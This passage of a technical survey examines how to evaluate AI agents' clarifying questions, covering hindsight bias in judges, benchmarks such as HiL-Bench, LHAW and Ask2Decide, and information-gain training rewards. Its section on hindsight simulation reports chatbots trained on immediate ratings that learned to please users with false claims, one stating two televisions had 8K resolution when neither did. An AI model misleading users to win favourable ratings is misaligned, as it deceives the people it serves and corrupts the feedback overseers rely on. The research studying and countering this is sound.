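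Session logs contain many such remarks. For example, a user may answer the agent's question and add "you didn't need to ask me that". Unlike the invented expert's claim, this comment is real evidence of how the user felt, but a model judge may treat it as the verdict and stop weighing p and L.

### What a warning achieves

Telling judges to ignore what they know about the outcome is the simplest remedy, but it does little when the judges are people. Van Sassen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that cautioning reviewers is ineffective, and Fischhoff likewise tried and failed to get students to answer as if they did not know the ending.

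Models respond better, though unevenly. Nakayashiki added three sentences to the lesson-writing instructions that told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand. Kapetanovic and colleagues told the judge to disregard earlier scores and revision notes. Brown and colleagues warned that any earlier review might be unreliable.

| What the researchers measured | Without warning | With warning |
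|---|---|---|
| Choosing the worse tool after a chance failure (Nakayashiki) | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| Change in score caused by the note about an earlier score, one task (Kapetanovic and colleagues) | −0.43 | −0.46 |
| Correct labels replaced by an earlier wrong label (Kapetanovic and colleagues) | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| Correct verdicts overturned by a false claim (Brown and colleagues) | 18% | 5% |
| Wrong verdicts corrected by a true claim (Brown and colleagues) | 30% | 12% |

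The last row is a reason for caution, because the warning made the judge less likely to accept what a reviewer said when the reviewer was right. Brown and colleagues also wrote the warning knowing what kind of claim it had to guard against, so it may work less well against remarks nobody anticipated.

Changing the model's task may have helped more than warning it. Nakayashiki also tried giving the model the same lesson-writing instructions after successes and failures, and explicitly allowed it to conclude that nothing needed to change. The worse-tool rate fell to 3.1%, although the experiment did not directly compare this approach with the warning. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend the most direct safeguard against the influence of earlier scores, which is to leave them out of the prompt.

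### The case for showing the judge what happened

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that judges should instead see more of the consequences before giving feedback. When models are trained on human ratings, people normally rate a chatbot's advice right after the conversation, so they have to predict how well it will turn out. The chatbot's own words influence that prediction. Training on such ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for making people optimistic, whether or not the advice is good.

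In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the user makes a decision after the conversation, such as whether to buy a product. A language model then simulates what happens next, and the evaluator rates the chatbot only after that simulation. The simulator can run without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by making false promises. Liang and colleagues show mathematically that the method generally reduces the problem, even when the simulator is the chatbot's own underlying model.

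They tested the idea on chatbots that gave shopping advice, with another language model as the evaluator during training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training but the real value of the advice fell. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with simulated consequences correctly said that none of the options had it.

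The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of one chatbot or the other. They scored each outcome −1 if the product lacked the feature the shopper needed and 0 if the shopper bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
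|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a judge who saw only the conversation could not have told the good chatbot from the bad one. Such a judge could also fail to tell necessary questions from unnecessary ones if an agent described every small choice as a serious risk. If 100 of these questions never changed a result, a judge who knew the outcomes would see that the agent had exaggerated.

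However, the outcome reveals a different kind of information in shopping advice than in a clarification request. The chatbot had a table of product features that the shopper could not see. When a television turned out not to have 8K resolution, the evaluator usually learned something that was already in the table, although in some cases the table was missing a feature. A foresight judge should have the table too. But when a user says "archive", the judge learns something the agent had no access to when it asked, and should not judge the agent as if it had.

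Training also averages over many cases, which cancels out luck as long as the feedback reflects how much each outcome mattered. Suppose, as before, that p is 20%, L is 60 minutes and c is 3 minutes. Each question then saves a net 9 minutes on average, although 80 out of 100 change nothing. Feedback in minutes would encourage the agent to ask. If a judge instead scores each case +1 for necessary and −1 for avoidable, the average is −0.6, which would discourage the agent from asking.

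Knowing the outcome therefore helps a judge assess whether the finished work is right, whether advice served the user, or how much harm a mistake caused. It is misleading when the judge is assessing whether a particular attempt to get information was sensible, because the agent had to make that attempt before it had the information.

### A precedent from emergency medicine

American health insurers face a similar problem when a patient goes to an emergency department with chest pain and turns out to have indigestion. Under the "prudent layperson" rule, they must cover the visit if a person with average knowledge of health could reasonably have expected serious harm without immediate care. Coverage therefore depends on the symptoms, not the final diagnosis. Congress applied the rule to Medicare and Medicaid managed care in 1997 and extended it to most private insurance in 2010.

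Raven, Lowe and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of Presenting Complaint vs Discharge Diagnosis for Identifying "Nonemergency" Emergency Department Visits*, examined what would happen if insurers judged visits by the discharge diagnosis instead of the presenting complaint. In a national sample of 34,942 visits, 6.3% ended with a diagnosis that a primary care doctor could have treated. But 88.7% of all visits began with the same complaints as those visits, and 12.5% of the visits with those complaints led to a hospital admission.

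The final diagnosis can single out a small group of visits as unnecessary, but patients can't tell from their symptoms whether theirs is one of them. An agent's clarifying questions may be similar. If the questions that proved pointless look the same in advance as those that prevented a mistake, an agent can avoid the pointless ones only by asking less in general. But an agent can often search the files before asking, so it is reasonable to expect more of it than of a patient with chest pain.

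### Cutting the record

A hospital supervisor usually knows how the patient is doing. Van Sassen and colleagues consider it neither feasible nor desirable to hide the outcome in daily practice, partly because bad outcomes prompt more feedback. With an agent it is much easier, since the log is a file that a developer can cut. The procedure could work like this:

1. The developer cuts the log immediately after the agent's question. The judge gets the request, the earlier messages, the tool results so far and a copy of the files as they were at that moment. The user's reply, later steps, ratings and earlier labels stay hidden.
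2. The judge writes down what the agent would probably have done without a reply, estimates p and L, and names any place where the agent should have looked first.
3. The judge labels the question, using the same figure for c as everyone else.
4. The developer reveals the answer and the rest of the log, and the judge estimates p and L again.
5. The developer stores both sets of estimates. The original label stands unless the judge can point to something in the cut record that they had overlooked.

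The copy of the files matters when the judge has tools, because a judge that queries the live customer database will find the duplicates already archived and so learn the user's answer without reading it.

Suppose a judge reads the cut record of the customer-table session and puts p at 20% and L at 60 minutes, which makes the question necessary. After seeing that the user chose "archive", the judge lowers p to 4%, below the 5% threshold, so the question would now count as avoidable. The developer keeps the first label and records the fall of 16 percentage points in p.

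Some changes to the label are justified. If the user replied "archive, as I said at the start", the judge can find that instruction in the original request. The agent had the request too, so the label should change to "avoidable". Without the fifth step, a developer could not tell such corrections from hindsight bias.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, though not on agents' questions. Plaum and colleagues showed that hiding the outcome can greatly change physicians' ratings. Jhang's results suggest that hiding it affects current models' probability estimates less. For model judges, hiding earlier scores and other people's verdicts may help more, since warnings did not fully remove their influence. The second estimate and the rule for changing labels have less support. If revealing the answer barely changes a judge's estimates across a few hundred cases, the developer can probably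 stop hiding answers from that judge.

The cut record still contains the agent's account of why it needed to ask, which may exaggerate the danger. Liang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by not showing the simulator the chatbot's words. A developer could similarly have the judge estimate p and L from only the request, the files and a neutral description of the choice, before showing it the question as the agent worded it.

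## Letting the test author decide: tasks with information removed

Before any agent starts work, a test author can decide which questions are necessary, so nothing that happens during the task can affect the labels. The author takes a complete task, removes a fact the agent will need, and records what was removed. A question about that fact counts as necessary, and any other question counts as a mistake.

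Suppose the full instruction was "Clean up the customer table and archive any duplicates". An author could turn it into a test like this:

1. Run some agents on the full instruction to confirm that they can do the job.
2. Delete the words about archiving, blur them ("deal with any duplicates appropriately"), or add a note elsewhere that contradicts them.
3. Record what is missing, the right answer, and several ways an agent might ask for it.
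4. Give the altered task to an agent with a question tool. A user simulator with access to the record supplies the answer when a question targets the gap.
5. Match the agent's questions to the record and calculate question precision and question recall.

### Building the gaps in HiL-Bench

Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built the 300 tasks of HiL-Bench this way and released them in April 2026. Half began as programming jobs in an existing test, SWE-Bench Pro, and half as database questions in another, BIRD. Annotators planted 1,131 gaps in the tasks. In 42% of the gaps, a fact is missing, as when a task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", which users would define differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools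 that names schools in the south.

An agent can notice many of the gaps only after it starts exploring. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the written request for each database task but no access to the database, its question recall fell from 61% to 11%.

Reviewers reject a gap if it fails any of seven criteria. The table shows how they apply to the question of whether to archive or delete duplicate customers.

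| Criterion | What it requires | Would "archive or delete" meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The gap could arise in real work | Yes |
| Criticality | Ignoring it makes the result wrong or unusable, beyond a minor polish | Yes, if deletion would be wrong |
| Objectivity | There is one exact answer | Yes |
| Vast search space | The agent can't guess the answer or find it by trying options | Doubtful, with only two options |
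| Independence | The answer to one gap doesn't reveal another | Depends on the other gaps |
| No contamination | The answer appears nowhere the agent can look | Only if there is no written policy |
| Non-contrived | The gap grows out of the task as it stands | Yes |

The fourth criterion is the strictest. Trinh and colleagues bar common engineering defaults, such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced developer could guess them. "Archive" may be such a default.

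Each task then goes through two automated checks. Without the question tool, the reference models must pass the task no more than 5% of the time. With all the answers supplied, at least one model should pass close to 90% of the time. If both conditions hold, the missing information is the main obstacle to a correct result.

The 5% limit applies to whole tasks, though. A task with four gaps would stay below it if one was unguessable, even if agents could easily guess the other three. Human reviewers, who go over every task in five or six rounds, therefore still have to judge whether each gap needs a question.

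### Matching and scoring the questions

The "human" that agents consult in HiL-Bench is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an older open model. It compares each question with the record and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues use a fixed model so that later results stay comparable. Against human labels, the model's matches had 97% precision and 91% recall, so it rejected about one relevant question in eleven.

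It also rejects questions that cover the general topic without identifying the specific gap. If one question covers two gaps, the model answers only for the one it matches more directly, and the agent has to ask again about the other. A real user might well prefer the combined question to a second interruption.

The main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of question precision and question recall. The agent that covered four of five gaps with 50 questions scored 14.5%. The published formula still counts a second question about the same gap as relevant, so repetition alone doesn't lower precision.

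The first results date from April 2026. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks solved: all facts given / agent must ask | Ask-F1 | Programming tasks solved: all facts given / agent must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% / 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% / 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% / 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% / 1.3% | 35.6% |
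| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% / 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% / 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% / 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% / 9.4% | 29.9% |

On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 but solved the most tasks. Its precision was poor (26.3%), but an agent can ask irrelevant questions and still finish a task as long as it gets all the missing information.

Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Trinh and colleagues' leaderboard listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. The leaderboard doesn't name its measure, but the scores are consistent with the share of tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the original paper, so it is safest to compare scores only within the leaderboard. The top score there is about twice that of Opus 4.6.

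It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from better questions, because a model can also solve more tasks by guessing better. The 5% check used models from early 2026. Running the newest models without the question tool would show whether the missing information is still too hard to guess.

An agent can also solve more tasks by following a blanket instruction to ask questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on the tasks. With its normal settings, Codex solved 7% of them. The researchers then told it that it must ask, that it would fail otherwise, and that even answers implicit in the code were not good enough. Codex increased its questions from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt and solved 53% of the tasks. Claude Code, given similar instructions, solved only 12%.

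Those instructions are good advice in HiL-Bench because every task has at least three gaps and the code never contains the answers. In ordinary work, they would lead an agent to ask about things it could have looked up, and the foresight standard treats such questions as avoidable. A test in which every task is missing information can't show whether an agent knows when it doesn't need to ask.

### Letting agents' failures grade the gaps

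In February 2026, Scale AI's *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had instead used a language model to remove the information, then run agents to see how much each removal mattered. Gulati and colleagues describe the two tests as complementary, because HiL-Bench adds a penalty for asking too much.

The language model first splits an instruction into pieces of information. It scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 on criticality (whether a wrong value would ruin the task) and on guessability (whether the agent could recover the piece if it were missing). A piece's priority is criticality × (1 − guessability). This is a rough version of pL, with 1 − guessability in place of p, the chance of a wrong guess, and criticality in place of L, the loss.

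The model can then delete the piece, make it vague, or replace it with a generic phrase. One task specifies sky-blue header cells in a spreadsheet and includes the exact colour code. In the altered versions, the agent sees only an instruction to change the background colour, or to use "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color".

Vague wording can hurt an agent's performance more than missing information. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the variants with deleted information and 19.2% of those with vague wording. Pu and colleagues think a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to assume confidently what it means, while a missing phrase may be easier to notice. They used deletion for the released test.

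Next, agents attempt each altered task several times without help, and the results decide its class:

- It is outcome-critical if every attempt fails.
- It is divergent if some attempts succeed and the end results vary.
- It is benign if every attempt succeeds.

A fourth class covers variants in which removing information leaves a different but complete task. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" can become "Find me all users", and an agent that returns everyone has done what it was told. Pu and colleagues discard a variant when all attempts end the same way and a model judge agrees that they completed the task as written. Of the 285 variants they kept, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

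The classes predict where answers help. Pu and colleagues gave the agents a simulated user for 100 variants from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use. With the user available, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70% of the outcome-critical variants, up from 14%. On the benign variants, it rose from 90% to 100%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85%. There were only 20 benign variants, so each of these last two changes amounts to two tasks.

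Pu and colleagues also divide the improvement by the number of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions on the MCP-Atlas variants, and its success rate rose by 32 percentage points, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points, but it asked more than twice as many questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question. The measure depends on how many attempts the researchers run, so it is only useful for comparing agents on the same set of tasks.

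An agent can gain more per question and still improve less overall. When the instructions described the user as a busy executive, Sonnet 4.5 asked 124 questions and raised its average score for partial progress by 16.7 points. When they described a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. It gained more per question with the executive (0.13 points against 0.09), but 8.9 points less in total. Choosing between the two requires deciding how much the extra 142 questions burden the user, which gain per question doesn't measure.

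### Where a fixed record goes wrong

Most real decisions about whether to ask are less clear-cut than those in HiL-Bench. An agent that is 80% sure of its default faces a difficult choice, but HiL-Bench excludes such cases, because a task that agents could pass 80% of the time by guessing would fail the 5% check. A high score shows that an agent asks when it would almost certainly fail otherwise, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent would ask at a p of 20% and hold back at 2%.

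An agent can also ask a sensible question that the test author didn't list. For example, it might ask whether a backup exists before it changes the customer table. If the author listed only "archive or delete", the agent is told "irrelevant question" and its precision drops. Suppose a task has four gaps, and one agent asks about all of them plus four reasonable questions that aren't on the list. It has 50% precision, 100% recall and an Ask-F1 of 66.7%. Another agent asks about only two of the gaps. It has 100% precision and 50% recall, which gives the same Ask-F1, even though it still lacks half of the missing information it needs to finish the task.

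The benign class in LHAW mixes two situations that a judge ought to separate. Sometimes the agent finds the missing fact in its files, so a question would have been avoidable. At other times it guesses and happens to be right. If a guess has a 20% chance of being wrong on each attempt, three attempts in a row will still succeed about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). The gap would then count as benign, although a 20% risk is well above the 5% at which asking about the customer table becomes worthwhile.

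More attempts wouldn't solve this entirely, because the author hides only one answer. Agents that archive by default succeed every time if the hidden answer is "archive", which makes the gap look benign. If it is "delete", they fail every time and the gap looks outcome-critical, although they had the same information. A label that depends on agents' success is therefore close to a hindsight label, even though the author fixes it before the agent under test begins.

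The classification also depends on which agents are tested. On the 31 programming variants that LHAW lists as outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% and Gemini 3 Flash 39%, so Sonnet 4.5 did not need many of the answers classed as critical. GPT-5.2 solved all of the divergent and benign variants. The definitions would produce exactly this pattern if GPT-5.2's own attempts had set the classes.

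Finally, a strict checker can make a trivial fact look essential. An agent that picks a slightly different blue for the header fails the spreadsheet task, but a real user could correct it in seconds, and a user who asked for "an appropriate color" might be annoyed by the question. HiL-Bench's criticality rule should exclude such cases, because it doesn't count a missing fact as critical if the result would be acceptable after a minor polish.

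An advantage of this method is that anyone with the record can reproduce the labels, subject to the matching model's errors. The agent can't get a better label by exaggerating its doubts, and a user's bad mood can't make a good question look pointless. The record also covers gaps the agent never mentioned, so guessing instead of asking lowers the agent's recall even when the guess is right. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) defends penalising lucky guesses on the grounds that "in production, luck runs out".

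The clear-cut cases are useful because an agent that fails to ask when it has almost no chance of guessing right is unlikely to handle finer judgments well. Developers can detect that failure, and even train on the labels, without hiring anyone to read the sessions. But they make a mistake if they treat every question outside the record of removed information as a waste of the user's time.

### Adding complete tasks and decoys

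One improvement is to keep the complete task in the test as a control. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 48 tasks. It includes each complete task and six other versions of it, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each running in four agent programs, produced 20,160 attempts.

Huang and colleagues scored separately whether the agent finished the work and whether it respected the constraints, including ones it hadn't been told about. Completion fell by 57.2 percentage points when the goal was unclear. An unclear constraint lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. A checker that looked only at the finished work would have classed many of the gaps in the constraints as harmless. In the customer table, for instance, an agent could remove every duplicate and still break a rule against deleting records.

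The separate score shows the damage, but it doesn't prove that the agent should have asked. If the test author removes every trace of a rule, the agent may have no reason to suspect that one exists. HiL-Bench's ban on contrived gaps addresses this by excluding requirements that no reasonable engineer would think of.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds decoys and doesn't use model runs for labelling. Its test, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning problems, such as scheduling drivers, in which a person or simulator playing the operator knows facts that the records lack. A solver, a program that calculates the best plan, works out whether each fact matters. It takes the problem with and without the fact and finds the plan whose worse result across the two versions is as good as possible. If one plan is the best in both, asking can't improve the decision and the fact scores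 zero. Otherwise, its score is the loss that remains.

In one task, two vehicles give door-to-door rides. The records list 11:40 as the time vehicle 1 must be back, but the operator knows that today the limit is 10:00. An agent that doesn't know which limit applies could end up with a plan 35% worse than the best one, even if it plans cautiously. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. This seems just as important, but it doesn't change which plan is best, so it serves as a decoy.

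A missing fact can even lower the possible profit without being worth a question. In a sweet-making task, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best recipe stays the same, so the manufacturer would earn $450 less whether or not the agent asked.

Of the 235 hidden facts, 131 are relevant and 95 are decoys. The three models that asked regularly, including GPT-6.1 Sol, learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the decoys before submitting a plan. On the larger solvable problems, the difference between the two rates disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task on those problems and learned only 37% of the relevant facts. Models that score respectably when every task has a fixed list of gaps may therefore still be poor at telling which answers matter.

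The solver's results also show why one label per fact may be too simple. Vehicle 1's deadline scores 0.353 if the agent knows none of the other hidden facts, but 0.007 once it knows them all. A 25-minute limit on each ride scores zero in the first case and 0.141 in the second. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if either score is above zero. A judge of a particular question would need to know what the agent had already learned when it asked.

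The calculation is based on what could go wrong, as seen before the agent knows the answer, so it is closer to the foresight standard than LHAW's classes are. However, it uses the worst case and ignores p, so an unlikely surprise counts as much as a probable one. It also requires a task with a measurable best plan. For the customer table, someone would first have to decide how many minutes of work a wrongly deleted record is worth.

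## Comparing runs with and without the user's answer

The solver in Ask2Decide can calculate whether a fact matters because each planning problem has a best plan. The customer table task has no such plan, but a developer can run the agent twice. When the agent asks whether to archive or delete the duplicates, the developer saves the session and the database, then runs two copies of the agent from that point. The developer gives one copy the user's answer and tells the other that nobody is available, so it has to finish on its own judgment. The developer then compares the two resulting databases, and if they differ, the answer mattered.

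With only one user, this comparison applies the hindsight standard, because the label depends on whether that user happens to say "archive" or "delete". Later versions include more users or measure how far an answer moves the agent towards the right result. Some of these come much closer to the foresight standard.

### Playing the conversation on

People who rate chatbots usually compare possible next messages without seeing how the conversation would continue after each one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this makes raters prefer a complete answer that assumes what the user meant over a clarifying question, which is only useful once the user replies. When they asked who the highest-paid football player was, GPT-4 named soccer players and Gemini named an American football quarterback, and neither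 asked which sport they meant.

Their alternative, double-turn preferences, postpones the rating until after the user has replied:

1. Take a query for which a dataset lists one or more acceptable answers, and simulate one user for each answer.
2. Have the model produce several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Let every simulated user reply to every question, and have the model give each user a final answer.
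4. Score each question, and the direct answer, by the share of users who got what they wanted.
5. If a question and the direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.

Suppose two users ask about football, each thinking of a different sport. A direct answer satisfies one of them and scores 50%, while a good question scores 100%. If the query has only one acceptable answer and the model already knows it, both options score 100% and the tie rule favours answering directly.

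Zhang and colleagues trained small models this way and scored, from 0 to 100, how well the final answers matched the ones users wanted. A version of Llama 2 that always asked a question scored 32.8 when trained this way and 28.3 when the training preferences came from a reward model built on ordinary ratings. A version that never asked scored about 21.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that could choose between asking and answering, using the tie rule. It asked a question for about 56% of the queries and scored 24.3, so asking less often went with a much lower score. One reason is that asking helped even when the query had a single acceptable answer. That may be partly because the simulated users could see the answer they were supposed to want. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it.

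This version was correct 53.7% of the time at picking out the queries that human annotators considered ambiguous, barely better than the 52.1% for random choices. A separate model trained to predict ambiguity was correct 59.0% of the time, yet using its choices led to slightly worse final answers. Asking about an ambiguous query doesn't help a model that can't use the reply, so labels based on results can reasonably differ from labels based on ambiguity.

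Suppose five users send the request about the customer table, and four of them want the duplicates archived. Archiving without asking satisfies 80% of them and asking satisfies all of them, so asking does better. The label no longer depends on which of the five sent the request, which makes it close to a foresight label.

There are two differences, though. Zhang and colleagues simulate one user per distinct answer, so they would have one who wants to archive and one who wants to delete, which effectively sets p, the chance that the default is wrong, at 50%. The tie rule also gives almost no weight to interrupting the user. If one user in 50 wanted to delete, asking would still win by 100% to 98%, although at a p of 2% it takes more of the users' time than it saves.

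### What a confirming answer is worth

If an agent is 80% sure that its user wants to archive, and the user answers "archive", the finished result is the same as it would have been without the question. Comparing results therefore gives the question no credit, even though the answer made the agent more certain. A graded score can capture this gain by measuring how much the answer raised the probability the agent assigned to what the user wanted.

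The usual measure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, in units called nats. If the user says "archive", the probability of the truth rises from 0.8 to 1, a gain of ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats. If the user says "delete", it rises from 0.2 to 1, a gain of ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats. Since four users in five say "archive", the average gain is 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats.

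| Chance that the default is wrong | Gain if the user confirms it | Gain if the user corrects it | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.10 |

On average, questions score higher when the agent had more doubt, as they should. But individual scores can be very misleading. A question with only a 2% chance of catching a mistake scores 3.91 nats when it catches one, more than 17 times what the much better question at 20% scores when the user confirms the default. A graded score for one answer is therefore still a hindsight score, though it treats confirmations more fairly than a yes/no label does.

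Like SAGE-Agent's certainty score, a gain in nats takes no account of L, the loss from a wrong default.

### Scoring a reply against the correct answer

Li and colleagues used a score of this kind to train their model to ask about financial tables. Their method, CIGAsk, has a language model read the conversation twice, once with the user's reply and once with the reply deleted. Each time, it calculates how probable the dataset's correct answer is:

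gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

This takes much less compute than running the task twice, because the model only has to read. In one example, a user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The trained model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and gave the correct figure of 73,260. Li and colleagues prompted another model to ask questions without training it to do so. That model asked for "more context", the user repeated the request, and the model answered 131,028.

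The gain is calculated by a frozen copy of the model, which training never changes. When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions, it asked questions on only 23% of the ambiguous queries, compared with 87% with the frozen copy. They think the scores shifted as the model learned, which made them unreliable.

They cap the gain at 2 nats, which limits the reward for a lucky question, and multiply it by 0.3. But the gain can only reward questions that the model asks, and this model started out never asking any. Li and colleagues therefore added a bonus that depends on whether the dataset labels the query ambiguous:

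| Query | Model asked | Model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

They then removed each part of the reward in turn. All four versions below also got a reward for a correct final answer. The last column gives a score out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones.

| Reward for asking | Asked on ambiguous queries | Asked on clear queries | Answer score |
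|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and bonus | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |
| Bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 |
| Gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 |

The model learned when to ask mostly from the dataset's ambiguity labels. Comparing the conversation with and without the user's reply mainly improved the questions. The comparison also made the model ask about more of the clear queries, perhaps because a reply can make the correct answer more probable even when the query is already clear.

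The 26% rate on clear queries matters because only 16% of the queries in PACIFIC, the dataset of financial questions, are ambiguous. If the test queries have the same mix, then out of 1,000 the model would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous queries and 218 clear ones, so about 61% of the queries it asks about would be clear. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to a different model, Gemma 2 9B, it asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. By the same calculation, about 17% of the queries it asked about would be clear.

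### Scoring a reply against the user's goal

A single correct figure works as a target for questions about a table, but an agent often has to carry out several actions for a user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a written statement of the user's whole goal as the target. They trained a small model, the clarifier, to watch an agent handle retail requests and decide after each tool call whether to ask the user a question. The clarifier earned zero for staying silent, and its reward for asking was the change in the log-probability of the goal after the question and reply, averaged over the goal's words and word fragments.

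In one session, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange scored −0.05; it added nothing because the customer had already said what they wanted. Asking about the payment method scored +0.65 because it led the customer to mention the gift card, which the agent needed. The archive question is different because the user never said what to do with the duplicates.

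Deng and colleagues also show, using Bayes' theorem, that the gain before averaging over words equals the logarithm of the ratio between how likely the reply is from a user with this goal and how likely it is from users in general. A reply that almost anyone would give therefore scores close to zero. Everyone who wants to archive says "archive", as do 80% of users overall, so the gain is ln(1/0.8), the same 0.22 nats as before.

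The trained clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. The agent's success rate on retail and airline tasks was 17.8%, compared with 15.4% without a clarifier and 18.0% when the user gave every detail at the start. Across five different agents, the average rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. The gains were modest, and there were only 50 airline tasks. The reward used in training measured what the user's reply contributed. When Deng and colleagues replaced it with a model judge's rating of each question's quality, success fell to 13.2%, which was worse than having no clarifier.

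Both methods require a target written in advance. *InfoPO* (2026) instead compares how likely the agent's next action is with and without the user's feedback. This makes it usable on tasks with no known answer, but a reply that pushes the agent in the wrong direction could also earn a high score.

### The same answer early and late

These methods all judge a question at the moment the agent asked it. Gulati and colleagues instead varied when the answer arrived. They turned off the question tool in 84 LHAW tasks with missing information and inserted the missing fact into the session as a casual user remark, opening with something like "By the way". The remark came 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the number of actions the agent normally took with full instructions. For comparison, they also ran every task with the fact included from the start and with it withheld throughout. With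 three attempts per condition and up to four models, the experiment took 6,048 runs.

The table gives the percentage of cases where at least one of the three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means information about what the user wants produced, and "input" means information about which data or files to use.

| Missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
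| Goal, tool-use tasks | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, programming tasks | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, programming tasks | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start. Most of the benefit was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. One task required data in a spreadsheet-friendly format, and the user wanted a CSV file. Agents that learned this early produced one. By the halfway point, two of the three models had started on a different format and had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished the task in the wrong format.

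Information about inputs kept some value until about halfway, probably because agents can explore a database and find the right table themselves. But the benefit at that point was small, since the difference between 36% and 33% is about one case out of 28.

This timing did not hold for the programming tasks, where goal information that arrived at the 90% mark still raised success from 46% to 71%. But agents discarded about ten actions when the answer came at 90%, compared with fewer than one at 10%. A third group of tasks, which simulated office work, revealed little because agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions.

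The same question can therefore be necessary early in a task and useless later. Suppose the agent deletes the duplicates, keeps no backup and only then asks whether it should have archived them. The records are gone whatever the user says, so runs compared from that point would end the same way, and the question would be labeled avoidable. An agent trained on this label may learn not to ask about duplicates at all, when it should have asked sooner. To catch such cases, the developer could also run the task with the answer supplied at the start, and label the question "too late" rather than "avoidable" if that changes the result.

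### How many runs it takes

An agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next at the same task. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 programming tasks. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. Results varied even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

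Random variation between runs can look like a benefit from asking. Pu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on the programming tasks in LHAW, with and without a simulated user it could question. Its average score for partial progress was 7 points higher with the user available, even though it never asked the user anything.

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time whether or not it gets the user's answer. If a developer runs it once with the answer and once without, there is a 25% chance that only the run with the answer succeeds. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the question was necessary. To detect a real 20-point improvement with reasonable confidence, the developer would need around 90 runs with the answer and 90 without. The developer could do this for a few important questions, but not for every question in a large log.

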